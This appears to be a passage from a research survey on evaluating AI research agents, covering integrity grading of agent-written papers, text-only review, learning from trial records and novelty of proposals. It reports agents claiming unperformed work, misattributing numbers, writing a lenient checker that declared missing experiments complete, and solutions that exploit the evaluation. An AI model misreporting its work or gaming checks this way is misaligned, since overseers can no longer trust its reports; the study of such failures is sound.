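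Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem. They had the original code and data, internet access and no time limit, and knew the requirements in advance. GPT-6 Astra then graded each of the 135 submissions four times on integrity (whether the paper honestly reports the work), completeness, and the scientist's own standard.

No submission met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The 21 that passed came from GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). The paper did not match the code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and the agent claimed work it had not done in 68.

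The check is strict, because a single failed criterion fails the whole submission. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the judgments in *Beyond fabrication*, and their totals imply about 18 integrity criteria per submission. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 18 only about 40% of the time. But strictness doesn't explain the weaker agents' results, because six of the nine still had no passes when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria.

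Another concern is that GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers and came first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same rubric. It passed 12, while the official judge passed 6. Both judges put the groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the pass rate, though 30 submissions are too few to be sure.

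Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent checked its own work too leniently. Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of kernels (a kind of mathematical function) at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing experiments against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never run.

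### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

To find out how often a failed integrity check means that the agent invented its results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. They found 53 unsupported claims. In 47 of these, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or metric. One paper, for instance, credited its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992, which came from the baseline run. The other 6 numbers had no source in the files.

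A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files will miss most of these errors. In this sample it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The group therefore built a checker that also looks at context:

1. It takes a number from the paper, together with the words around it or the labels of its table row and column.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
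3. It scores how well the words in each entry's name and file path match the words from the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different values as decoys. It certifies the original number only if its best score reaches 0.12 and is higher than the score of every decoy.

The score in step 3 is

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both together × words from the paper)

If the paper supplies six words and the file entry five, with three in common, there are eight distinct words and the score is 3 / √(8 × 6), or 0.43. One submission reported a result of 0.1000, which appears 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

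Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. But the checker certifies only about a quarter of all numbers, and the annotators could trace most of the others too. An uncertified number is therefore more likely to be right than wrong, so evaluators should treat it as one that still needs checking rather than as an error.

Across 99 submissions, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, even though the official judge had rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. For each paper, the judge applies only two or three criteria about where the numbers came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reports its headline results correctly and the rest less carefully, but they haven't confirmed this.

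### What reviewers miss without the code

Conference reviewers normally judge the text of a paper, and automated reviewers often do too. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a text-only review misses. In its setup, ResearchArena, three agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. An automated reviewer scored the text alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs, and the researchers inspected the papers and files themselves.

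| Agent | Score from text alone | Score with code and logs | Results or settings that don't match the files | Fake references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

On text alone, Claude Code's average score fell between those of human papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). This is weak evidence of quality, because the automated reviewer barely distinguishes the two groups. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher on average, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher.

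Claude Code's lead over Codex fell from 0.52 points to 0.09 when reviewers had access to the files. Some of this drop may have come from using different reviewers with different instructions. To isolate the effect of the files, the same reviewer would have to grade each paper with and without them. The researchers' own inspection is stronger evidence, because they compared the papers directly with the files.

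A much larger experiment also shows that reviewers can tell little from text alone. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, that wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. Reviewers who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor later turned 276 reviewer criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The major criticisms overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases and the minor ones in 24 of 120, so nobody could have known which objections mattered without running the code.

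The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. A ledger like this makes misattributed numbers much easier to catch, but the agents still misinterpreted correct numbers. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated a result that wasn't statistically significant as proof that there was no effect.

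### What one workshop acceptance shows

One of the AI Scientist's three submissions passed peer review at a workshop, a result often cited as evidence that AI can do research. It shows that the system can produce a passable workshop paper, but not that it can do so reliably. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and if three papers each had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time.

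*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that the system's developers withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned to do with any that passed. They judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

The group also built an automated reviewer and reported that it performs about as well as human reviewers. Measured against a conference's decisions, both have a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is the average of the share of good papers they accept and the share of bad papers they reject. But their errors differ. Human reviewers accepted 17% of the bad papers and rejected 52% of the good ones, while the automated reviewer, tested on papers from 2025, accepted 52% of the bad ones and rejected 17% of the good ones. The comparison isn't exact because the papers came from different conferences, but a reviewer that accepts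 about half of the bad papers is poorly suited to screening the output of a system that can write them cheaply.

### Why novelty is hard to judge

People who prefer scores reply that this standard is much harder to apply. Expert reviewers often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

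Their own method avoids some of this noise. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The reviewers scored one of Claude's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers knew the questions well, but they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The method also takes days of expert time, which is why the study covers only two papers.

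Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents did not significantly misrepresent their results. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The reviewers complained that the agents gave up on good hypotheses after small, weak experiments and then drew sweeping negative conclusions.

Measures of novelty also disagree. In the project that Maier describes, two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with similar human preprints and rated the human ones only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a 10-point scale. The gap was much larger in a comparison of papers on continual learning, where 90% of 166 human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. However, leading conferences had accepted all 166 human papers, so these papers were probably better than the preprints in the other comparison.

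In *TruthInsightBench* (2026), four coding agents earned 8 to 9 of the 10 points for novelty. They earned only about 2 of 15 for testing their claims against controls and almost none of the 10 for checking them on other data. An agent can easily make a new claim if it doesn't need good evidence, so novelty should count only once the evidence is sound.

Critics can also object that InnovationEval has only one target technique, SDPO, and that an agent might fail to match it but still discover something else. The ResearchGym benchmark is broader, with five papers that Garikaparthi and colleagues divided into 39 sub-tasks, but its agent used the older GPT-5 and rarely beat the baseline.

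*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports much better results on three published papers. Agents were given each paper's research question but not its findings, which were divided into 10 to 12 parts. The paper's system, Station, has six agents that choose their own directions, a supervisor that discourages them from changing course too soon, and regular prompts to reconsider the value of their work. It recovered 62.7% of the findings, compared with 15.4% for a multi-agent version of Codex and 14.4% to 20.6% for a later version of The AI Scientist. One of the three papers dates from 2025, so the models may have seen it in training. But the other systems used the same models, so that exposure doesn't easily explain the gap. A model's poor result in one system is therefore weak evidence about what it can discover.

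Another reply is that many useful advances combine known ideas. Karpathy's 20 changes made training 11% faster whether or not any of them was new. This is a good reason not to require novelty from every loop, but it is a weak defense of the agents in InnovationEval. Sol's 15% measures performance, and Sol got credit for it even though its method seems to have copied earlier ones.

### When the agent must build its own test

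In open-ended research, the agent is not given a finished evaluator. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can build one. Nine models each had three hours and up to $200 to build a test of at least 100 questions that would rank 13 other models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks. The agents could see reference scores from six of the benchmarks and try their questions on four of the models. The remaining scores and models stayed hidden until the agents had submitted their tests.

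The main measure of ranking is

pairwise agreement = pairs of models in the same order as on the benchmark / all pairs

Guessing gives 50%, and the researchers put the ceiling at 91% because the benchmarks give conflicting results. The best test, by Grok 4.7, reached 75%. A random sample of 120 public tasks, drawn from sources that people had chosen, reached 68%. Only four of the eight agents whose tests ran to completion did better than this sample on the same models.

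Some agents fitted their tests too closely to the scores they could see. Fable 5.1 came closest to the score levels of the visible benchmarks, but Grok did best on the hidden ones. Even Grok had weighted its questions to reproduce the visible results, so 6 of its 20 questions on office work carried almost all the weight. Equal weights would have matched the benchmarks' scores better in coding and office work. Each model made only one attempt, so the ranking could easily change.

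A loop that used the best of these tests to choose between two models would pick the wrong one about a quarter of the time. Successive versions of a training recipe usually differ much less than these models do, so the error rate would probably be higher when comparing recipes. Over hundreds of trials, the loop could keep many changes that made the recipe worse.

### Would higher scores predict discovery?

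If loops that achieve larger gains also made better discoveries, evaluators could use scores instead of expert review. The submissions that Lee and colleagues collected allow a first test. Some of their 15 problems require a better result on a metric, while others require the agent to test a hypothesis or find where a method fails. Researchers could check whether the agents that do best on the first kind also do best on the second.

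A correlation across only nine agents might just mean that stronger models are better at everything. A more convincing study would run one model in many different harnesses, measure each loop's gain on held-out data, and have experts review its report and code without knowing the score. Each loop would also have to predict where its improvement should work and where it should fail, so that researchers could test its explanation in new settings.

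Du and Chung give one reason to doubt that the correlation would be strong. In one of their tasks, agents had to train small neural networks and explain how the networks remember and forget. The agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead of explaining it, and they rarely found the published explanation of how some networks abruptly discard old information. They recovered 41.9% of the findings on this task, compared with 70.4% and 75.8% on the two tasks that supplied a trained model.

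## Whether the loop learns from its own results

A typical chart of a research loop shows the best score so far improving over hundreds of trials. This doesn't by itself show that the loop is learning, because the best score so far can only improve or stay the same, and the chart could look similar if the agents ignored every result.

A loop's score can rise even if the agent learns nothing from earlier trials. If an agent makes 200 independent guesses of varying quality, the best will be much better than a typical one. A loop that keeps helpful edits and reverts the rest also accumulates their gains. For example, if each edit has a 2% chance of helping, regardless of earlier results, the loop will keep about four edits over 200 trials, and its score will rise with each one.

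An agent that learns from its earlier results should propose better edits than it would without them. To test this, researchers have to remove those results, keep everything else the same and compare the edits. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* that a strong final strategy may just be the best of many samples. On some problems, elaborate feedback seems to add little. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* found that simple and complex search methods performed about equally well at finding mathematical bounds when they used the same search space.

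### Giving agents the wrong results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether agents learn from their results by comparing runs with real results to runs with false ones. The agents had to find genes that produce a particular effect when switched off. In each of five rounds, they chose 128 of more than 18,000 genes and then saw the measurements. For the false results, the researchers shuffled the measurements among the genes. This kept the format and numbers in the prompt the same but left the agents nothing useful to learn from them.

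Across five datasets, with five runs on each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 of the genes when given the true results and 54 when given shuffled results. On one dataset, it found 59 when given the true results, while random picks would have found about 23. The model evidently had some knowledge of genes before the first round, but it didn't learn anything useful from the experiments.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so this finding is weak evidence about current agents. But shuffling the results is an easy control that researchers could apply to any loop.

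### Removing the shared trial record

Ning and colleagues tested a training loop by removing its shared trial record. They ran 200 trials of Parameter Golf without it, with the same starting recipe, specialist roles and model as the main run.

| First 200 trials | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements | 16 | 3 |
| Best score (bits per byte) | 1.0731 | 1.0774 |
| Trial that reached the best score | 176 | 75 |
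| Trials over the evaluation time limit | 19.0% | 61.5% |
| Specialists with at least one improvement, out of ten | 8 | 2 |

Without the record, the loop found three improvements, none of them in its last 125 trials. Together they still lowered the score by 0.0036, 46% of the 0.0079 reduction achieved with the record.

The agents in this arm could still see the best score and the code behind it, their instructions and background files, and the result of any trial they submitted in the same session. They lost the leaderboard, the summary of earlier hypotheses, the ten most recent trials and the tools for reading older code. The harness also stopped them from opening the log files directly. This mattered because 57.9% of the shell commands that the researchers could analyze in the main run accessed those files.

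The experiment therefore measures the value of the history, not of all feedback, because the best code already includes the successful edits. The code does not record the failed ones.

Much of the difference may come from whether the agents knew how little evaluation time was left. The best recipe already used almost all of the ten minutes allowed, so an edit that slowed evaluation even slightly could break the limit. Agents could see this from the recent trials in the record. When those were withheld, the agents went over the limit in 123 of 200 trials.

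The time limit probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Among trials that stayed within it, 16 of 162 (about 10%) were improvements with the record, and 3 of 77 (about 4%) were improvements without it. In another run, ten identical agents with the record went over the limit in 59.0% of trials, almost as often as the specialists without it, but still found 10 improvements. So the record seems to help in other ways, and it isn't enough by itself to keep agents within the limit. The specialists without the record made proposals nearly as varied as those of the specialists with it, so they didn't lack ideas. Ning and colleagues could separate these effects by telling agents how long the best recipe takes to evaluate, but nothing else about earlier trials.

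The experiment's main weakness is that the group ran each arm only once. The arm with the record is the first 200 trials of the 900-trial run. Trials within a run aren't independent, because every improvement changes the base for later edits, and a run can get stuck on a base that leaves little room for improvement. If they were independent, a split as uneven as 16 to 3 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Without repeated runs, we don't know how much two identical arms would differ. The observed difference is large enough that the record probably helps, but how much it helps is very uncertain.

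*AutoScientists* (2026) includes a similar comparison. On a task about communication between cells, the score fell from 0.924 to 0.435 when agents could no longer see one another's results or comments. Each agent still kept its own private record, so the comparison measures the value of sharing results rather than of having them. This drop is also the largest, proportionally, the paper reports.

Ding and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback. Their agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, chose 384 of 3,840 examples to train a model in mathematics. In the full system, agents analyzed each result and carried the findings forward. In one alternative, agents developed every strategy without knowledge of earlier ones, and in another they were given only the scores and a list of what they had tried.

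The model trained with the full system's best strategy solved 17 of the 30 competition problems that guided the search, compared with 15 for the best alternative. On four held-out benchmarks, it averaged 65.6%, compared with 63.0%. The differences are small, and the budget allowed only five trials per run. The full system's figure is also the best of three runs, so the comparison is fair only if each alternative also had three runs.

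The group also traced how earlier findings led to later strategies. In a run on choosing programming examples, the winning strategy removed repetitive examples but kept the lengths similar, because an earlier attempt to shorten the examples had failed. This makes learning plausible, but it is weaker evidence than an ablation, because someone looking back through a long enough log can usually find an earlier trial that seems to explain a later success.

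### Erasing an agent's memory halfway

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on single agents. They took a run near its midpoint and continued it in two ways from the same code. In one branch, the agent carried on with its memory intact. In the other, they restarted the agent and erased its conversation, its notes and the comments in the code. They then scored the next version that each branch saved:

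gain = score of the next version with memory − score of the next version without memory

They looked only at the next version because an agent that keeps working may soon rediscover what it lost.

Over 32 tasks, the average gain from memory ranged from −0.013 for Kimi K2.7 Code to +0.145 for LongCat 2.0. Kimi's average was negative because a few unfinished versions scored zero. Memory helped every model more often than it hurt, including Kimi, which improved on 17 tasks and got worse on 10.

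Individual cases show how memory helped. On a sorting task, GPT-5.5 had abandoned a method that scored poorly, but went back to it after losing its memory. On a system-optimization task, Gemini 3.1 Pro came up with the same plan in both branches, but could reproduce the settings that made the program fast only in the branch with memory.

Memory can also preserve a mistake. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried a strong algorithm, measured it as slow and abandoned it. The branch with memory then stuck to a weaker approach, while the restarted agent tried the strong algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the branch with memory. On another task, GLM-5.2 kept refining its chosen direction, while the restarted agent did better with a more aggressive version of the same idea.

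A large gain from memory doesn't necessarily mean that an agent learns well. Suppose that one agent's next version scores 0.70 without memory and 0.74 with it, while a second agent's scores 0.45 and 0.59. The second agent gains more than three times as much, but its proposals are worse in both conditions. LongCat may be like the second agent, since its Solution Framing score was the second lowest of the seven models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score and gained only 0.036, perhaps because it can propose a good solution without much help from earlier attempts. Evaluators should report the scores with and without memory, not just the difference.

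Part of the gain may also come from already understanding the code rather than from earlier experimental results. A restarted agent has to work out what unfamiliar code does before it can improve it. To estimate this part of the gain, a third branch could give the restarted agent an explanation of the code but no earlier results.

### Carrying lessons to another task

Li and colleagues also tested whether experience from one task helps on another. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on a source task. It then attempted each of 19 other tasks three times, using lessons from a source task in the same category. The researchers compared these attempts with the model's three original runs without lessons.

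| Model | Change in avg@3 | Change in best@3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |
| LongCat 2.0 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

Kimi K2.7 Code also improved on avg@3 but not on best@3. LongCat had the largest gain from memory within a task but the worst result here, so an agent that relies heavily on its own history can't necessarily turn that history into useful advice.

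DeepSeek's improvement came largely from avoiding complete failures. Without lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with lessons none did. Raising those 13 runs to an average of 0.41 would by itself account for the whole gain of 0.093. DeepSeek's lessons emphasized checking constraints, verifying results and restoring earlier versions, which is useful advice that a person could have put in the prompt from the start. Comparing the lessons with general advice of this kind would show whether the experience itself mattered.

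Some lessons did harm because the agent applied them where they didn't fit. Opus had learned to store results for reuse, and it spent six rounds trying this on a text-comparison task where most inputs were different, so storing results only added work. The stored-answer trick that inflated Gemini's score on the digest task also came from a lesson.

For Opus, GPT-5.5 and GLM, the short lesson files raised avg@3 by an average of 0.035, while access to the complete files from the source task lowered it by 0.007. GLM gained 0.040 with its own lessons but lost 0.012 with LongCat's. These results suggest that a larger record is not automatically better, and that the agent has to be able to find and use what is relevant.

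### When the results have little to teach

A loop may also fail to learn because its results contain little useful information. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated greenhouse, in which three low-cost language models each managed four compartments for a year. A crop takes 180 days, so each compartment could grow about two. For each crop, the model set the temperature, carbon dioxide, light and ventilation. At the end of the year it recommended one combination of settings, and the researchers calculated the profit from that combination in weather the model had never seen.

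The group split every campaign into two branches after the first planting. In one, the agent could read measurements while the crops were growing. In the other, it saw only the totals for finished crops.

The measurements almost never changed what the agents planted. In 94% to 100% of the branches with measurements, depending on the model, the agent planted new crops only after the first ones had finished. Across 48 sites, the measurements didn't improve the final recommendations. Average profit was 0.30 to 0.76 euros per square meter lower with measurements, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

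The study's classical optimizer used the measurements to choose what to plant in midseason, and it gained nothing from them either. The totals for finished crops probably contained most of the useful information, so the agents may have lost little by waiting, and their results don't show that the models ignore feedback.

The agents might have learned from those totals. Their final recommendations earned 1.27 to 2.65 euros per square meter more than their first guesses, although only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's gain was statistically significant. The experiment can't confirm that the agents learned from the totals, because both branches received them. Trying several combinations and recommending the best would also have produced a gain. These campaigns cost less than 10 cents each, so stronger models may behave differently.

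Noise can make results misleading as well as uninformative. In one run by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose data to fine-tune a small model. One selection scored 0.52 on a 50-question check, compared with 0.48 for the original model, and the agent spent six rounds trying to match or beat that score. The difference was smaller than the standard error of about 0.07, so it was very little evidence of an improvement. On the full set of 541 questions, none of the agent's selections beat the original model.

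More specific feedback can greatly improve an agent's results. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs for a simulated robot and revise them after seeing how they performed. Claude Opus 5's programs succeeded in 25% of held-out tests when it received only the final outcome of each attempt, and in 52% when it received the outcome of each step, such as locating or grasping an object.

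In a task where the robot had to hang up a tool, the agent saw only the final outcome at first, so it kept changing the last movement and reached 7% success. The error came earlier, because the program's estimate of the position of the tool's ring was wrong. Feedback on each step exposed this, and success rose to 90%. But on a syringe-packing task, the more detailed feedback lowered success from 90% to 50%, so the best form of feedback seems to depend on the task.

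Chen and colleagues also found that newer models differ greatly in how much they improve after feedback. Opus 5 at its highest tested effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all started with success rates of 43% to 45%. After two rounds of feedback, Opus 5 reached 74%, Fable 5.1 reached 64% and Astra reached 48%. The researchers planned five runs per task for each model, which makes the comparison more reliable than single runs would. But they didn't test the models on two revisions without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

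### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test would give every arm the same starting recipe and the current best code. One arm would also get the true record, another no record, and a third the record with its results shuffled. Shuffling keeps the prompt about the same length, but the false results can mislead the agent. If the shuffled arm does worse than the arm with the true record, this shows that the agent uses the results. Showing that true results are better than none requires comparing the arm with the true record to the arm without a record.

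Researchers would have to repeat each arm several times and treat the run, not the trial, as the unit of comparison. This doesn't have to take much compute. Ning and colleagues estimate that all 97 trials in their CIFAR-10 run took less than 10 GPU-hours of training, so five runs of each of three arms would take less than 150. Parameter Golf would take much more, up to about 8,000 GPU-hours for the same 15 runs at 200 trials each.

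The arms also need equal budgets, in total cost as well as in trials, because agents with the record read longer prompts.

Finally, the researchers have to show that the results contain something to learn. They could give a classical optimizer the same true and shuffled results on a version of the task with a fixed list of settings. If the optimizer does no better with the true results, an agent's failure to improve is little evidence about its ability to learn. They should also score the final recipes on held-out data. In one of Ding and colleagues' experiments, the average score on the problems used to guide the search rose from 47.8% to 54.4% late in the runs, while the score on a held-out competition fell from 46.7% to 41.1%. With only 30 problems in each competition, the fall could be noise, but it could also mean that the agents were overfitting to the problems used to guide the search.

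## What kinds of change the agents propose

An agent that learns from its results may still learn only which hyperparameter values work best. Some consider a loop that does only this an expensive optimizer, and Xiaoyi Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that such agents would offer little beyond classical tuning methods. Others reply that a verified gain is worth the same to the user, whatever produced it.

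Knowing what kinds of change an agent proposes is most useful for predicting what the loop will do next. Gains from tuning are likely to run out once the settings are close to their best values, but an agent that can change the method itself may get further.

### Large gains without a new method

*AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the second view. Its agents supervise reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and a grader rewards its correct answers, and they can change the recipe during training. In one experiment, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol supervised the mathematics training of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They made 131 initial proposals, and 20 changes reached the training run, all of them refinements of the existing recipe. Three proposals would have redesigned the learning rule, but the system adopted none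 of them.

The adopted changes included fixing how the grader matched multiple-choice answers, correcting two reference answers, and penalizing wrong answers that repeat themselves. The agents also raised a setting that encourages varied answers, moving it from 0.001 to 0.004 in several steps. On the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition, the resulting model averaged 66.7%, compared with 46.7% for a model trained with the unchanged recipe.

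A general coding agent using the same language model made only 21 proposals, mostly about optimization and system configuration, and the model it produced averaged 50.0%. The agent did not look for faults in the grader. Fixing such faults is neither tuning nor a new method, so an evaluation that counts only those two kinds of change would miss it.

The system's selection process also favors modest changes. Three agents rank the proposals by expected benefit, strength of evidence, risk, how easily the change can be undone, and how much it would disrupt training. A new learning rule would do badly on most of these criteria even if it were a good idea. The share of proposals (3 of 131) is therefore better evidence of what the agents come up with than the share of adopted changes (0 of 20).

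### Labeling each proposal

The simplest way to measure what agents propose is to label every trial by the kind of change it makes and count the trials under each label. Ning and colleagues count a trial as architectural if it came from the architecture specialist or had architecture as its recorded domain. They include crashes and other failures because they want to measure ideas rather than successes.

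| Task | Architectural trials | Share | Roles assigned to architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 95 of 900 | 10.6% | 1 of 10 |
| NanoChat-D12 | 42 of 200 | 21.0% | 1 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | 20 of 97 | 20.6% | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 157 of 1,197 | 13.1% | |

The shares closely follow the number of roles. All roles submitted similar numbers of trials, and exactly equal numbers would have made the total 12.5%. The 13.1% therefore mostly reflects how the researchers divided the work. A team with two architecture specialists out of five would have had a much higher figure.

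Ning and colleagues call the count a strict lower bound on program changes, because other specialists also rewrite code. In NanoChat-D12, for example, the systems specialist moved all layers onto a faster attention routine. But the count can also be too high, since the architecture specialist may make small adjustments, such as adding one layer. Someone would have to read the code changes to find out which error is larger.

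The share of proposals is also a poor guide to where the gains came from. In the CIFAR-10 task, none of the four improvements came from the architecture specialist. The final recipe keeps the original network, skips most of the validation checks, trains for 42 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 45, raises the learning rate and shortens the warmup. In NanoChat-D12, most of the gain came from training on more text. The same kind of loop added more new code to the Parameter Golf recipe, including a gate on the output of each attention head and an extra loss term that applies only during evaluation.

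Agents can also label their own proposals. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a loop that requires the agent to state, before each run, which part of the search space it is changing, why the change should work, and what result would count as failure. The outcome can't influence a label written in advance, but an agent may still describe a small adjustment as a major change, so evaluators should check the labels against the code.

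### How instructions and rules change the mix

The mix of changes an agent proposes can shift a lot even when the model stays the same. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, an agent designed an image classifier. Only 2 of its first 42 hypotheses (5%) changed code, and the others changed settings. The researchers then gave it access to published papers, told it to base its hypotheses on them, and explicitly permitted code changes. After that, 16 of 21 hypotheses (76%) changed code.

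The average successful change added 0.19 percentage points of accuracy, down from 0.29, excluding the first hypothesis. That hypothesis, which added a standard component to each block of the network, gained 21.4 points, about 80% of the total improvement on that dataset.

The later code changes were still useful, because the agent had been stuck. Before the researchers stepped in, only 6 of its 29 hypotheses (21%) had helped, by an average of 0.17 points. Afterward, the success rate rose to 38%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%, which removed about 30% of the remaining errors. This was a single run and several things changed at once, so we can't tell whether the papers or the permission to edit code made the difference.

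The paper attributes the agent's preference for small steps mainly to the keep-or-revert rule. A bold change may need several adjustments before it beats a well-tuned recipe, but the rule requires discarding it after one failed trial. The agent also became more cautious after bold ideas failed. Late in the project, it repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another variation on the current one. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) likewise says that loops without outside direction tend to end up refining their current best configuration.

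Researchers can use the prompt to push agents toward structural changes. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), for example, instructs its agent not to simply change a known model's hyperparameters. If an agent given such a prompt proposes mostly structural changes, it may only be following instructions. A fair comparison between models therefore needs the same prompt and the same rule for keeping changes.

### Measuring variety

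A second approach ignores the type of change and measures how much the proposals differ from one another. Ning and colleagues compare the text of the hypotheses, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Each new hypothesis joins the most similar existing group if the similarity is at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise starts a new group. They then calculate

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

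variety = exp(H)

where pᵢ is the share of proposals in group i. H is the entropy of the group sizes, and exp(H) is the number of equally large groups that would have the same entropy.

If eight proposals fall into four groups of two, every share is ¼, H is ln 4, and the variety is 4. If five proposals are about the learning rate and the other three are each in a group of their own, there are still four groups, but H is 1.07 and the variety is only 2.9 because one group dominates.

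The group compared four ways of organizing the agents on Parameter Golf, with 200 trials each:

| Organization | Variety, exp(H) | Share of trials in largest group | Improvements | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist roles with the shared trial record | 134.8 | 3.5% | 16 | 1.0731 |
| Specialist roles without the record | 121.7 | 2.5% | 3 | 1.0774 |
| Single agent | 61.9 | 17.5% | 14 | 1.0754 |
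| Ten identical agents | 41.1 | 12.0% | 10 | 1.0745 |

Variety alone did not improve results. The specialists without the record had about twice the variety of the single agent but found only 3 improvements, compared with the single agent's 14, probably because they lacked feedback. The ten identical agents had the least variety, yet reached a better score than the single agent. Each arrangement had only one run, so the smaller differences could be chance. In the larger study by Zou and colleagues, the number of distinct kinds of solution per step was also unrelated to the result.

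The measure has other limits. Dividing agents into roles raises the measured variety almost automatically, because an agent told to work on the tokenizer will use different words from one told to work on the optimizer. A loop that tuned 130 different numbers could also show about as much variety as one that tried 130 new algorithms. And the figure grows with the number of trials, reaching 439.6 for the full run of 900, so only runs of the same length are comparable.

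Low variety in an agent's proposals can reveal a specific problem. The single agent's largest group had 35 proposals, of which 32 edited the same set of optimizer coefficients and failed before using any GPU time. An evaluator who saw only the 14 improvements would not know that the agent had used 16% of its trials this way.

### Reviewing solutions for novelty

Neither labels nor variety can show whether an idea is new. Li and colleagues addressed this by sorting the 252 best-of-three solutions in their review into eight categories:

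| Category | What the solution does |
|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | Changes only constants |
| Training signal or data | Changes the reward, the loss or the training data |
| Structural swap | Replaces the starting method with a textbook method |
| Stacking | Combines two or more known improvements |
| Search and hardcode | Searches for an answer and writes it into the code |
| Evaluation hacking | Exploits predictable features of the test |
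| Novel approach | Uses an idea clearly outside the standard techniques for the task |
| Other | Is incomplete, broken or impossible to classify |

Stacking was the largest category, with 111 solutions (44%). Only three solutions (1.2%) counted as novel, fewer than the 16 that exploited the evaluation.

The language model Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions, with access to the task description, an account of the standard technique, the complete code change, the version history and the agent's journal. The researchers told it to choose an ordinary category when in doubt, because they considered a false claim of novelty worse than a missed one. People then checked every solution the model had labeled novel and kept the label only if the central idea clearly went beyond established approaches.

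This check can remove false claims of novelty but can't recover novel ideas the model missed, because nobody reviewed the other solutions. To estimate how many it missed, people could read a random sample of the solutions in the ordinary categories without seeing the model's labels.

The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat 2.0, which were not the highest-scoring models. GLM built a number-comparison circuit that needs no spare working bits. Kimi predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the image moves and then correcting the errors. LongCat had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible, and it found a few bits in the normalization layers that the whole network depends on. All three solutions used familiar components in ways unusual for the task. Predicting video from estimated motion is an established technique, so a stricter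 reviewer might not count Kimi's solution as novel.

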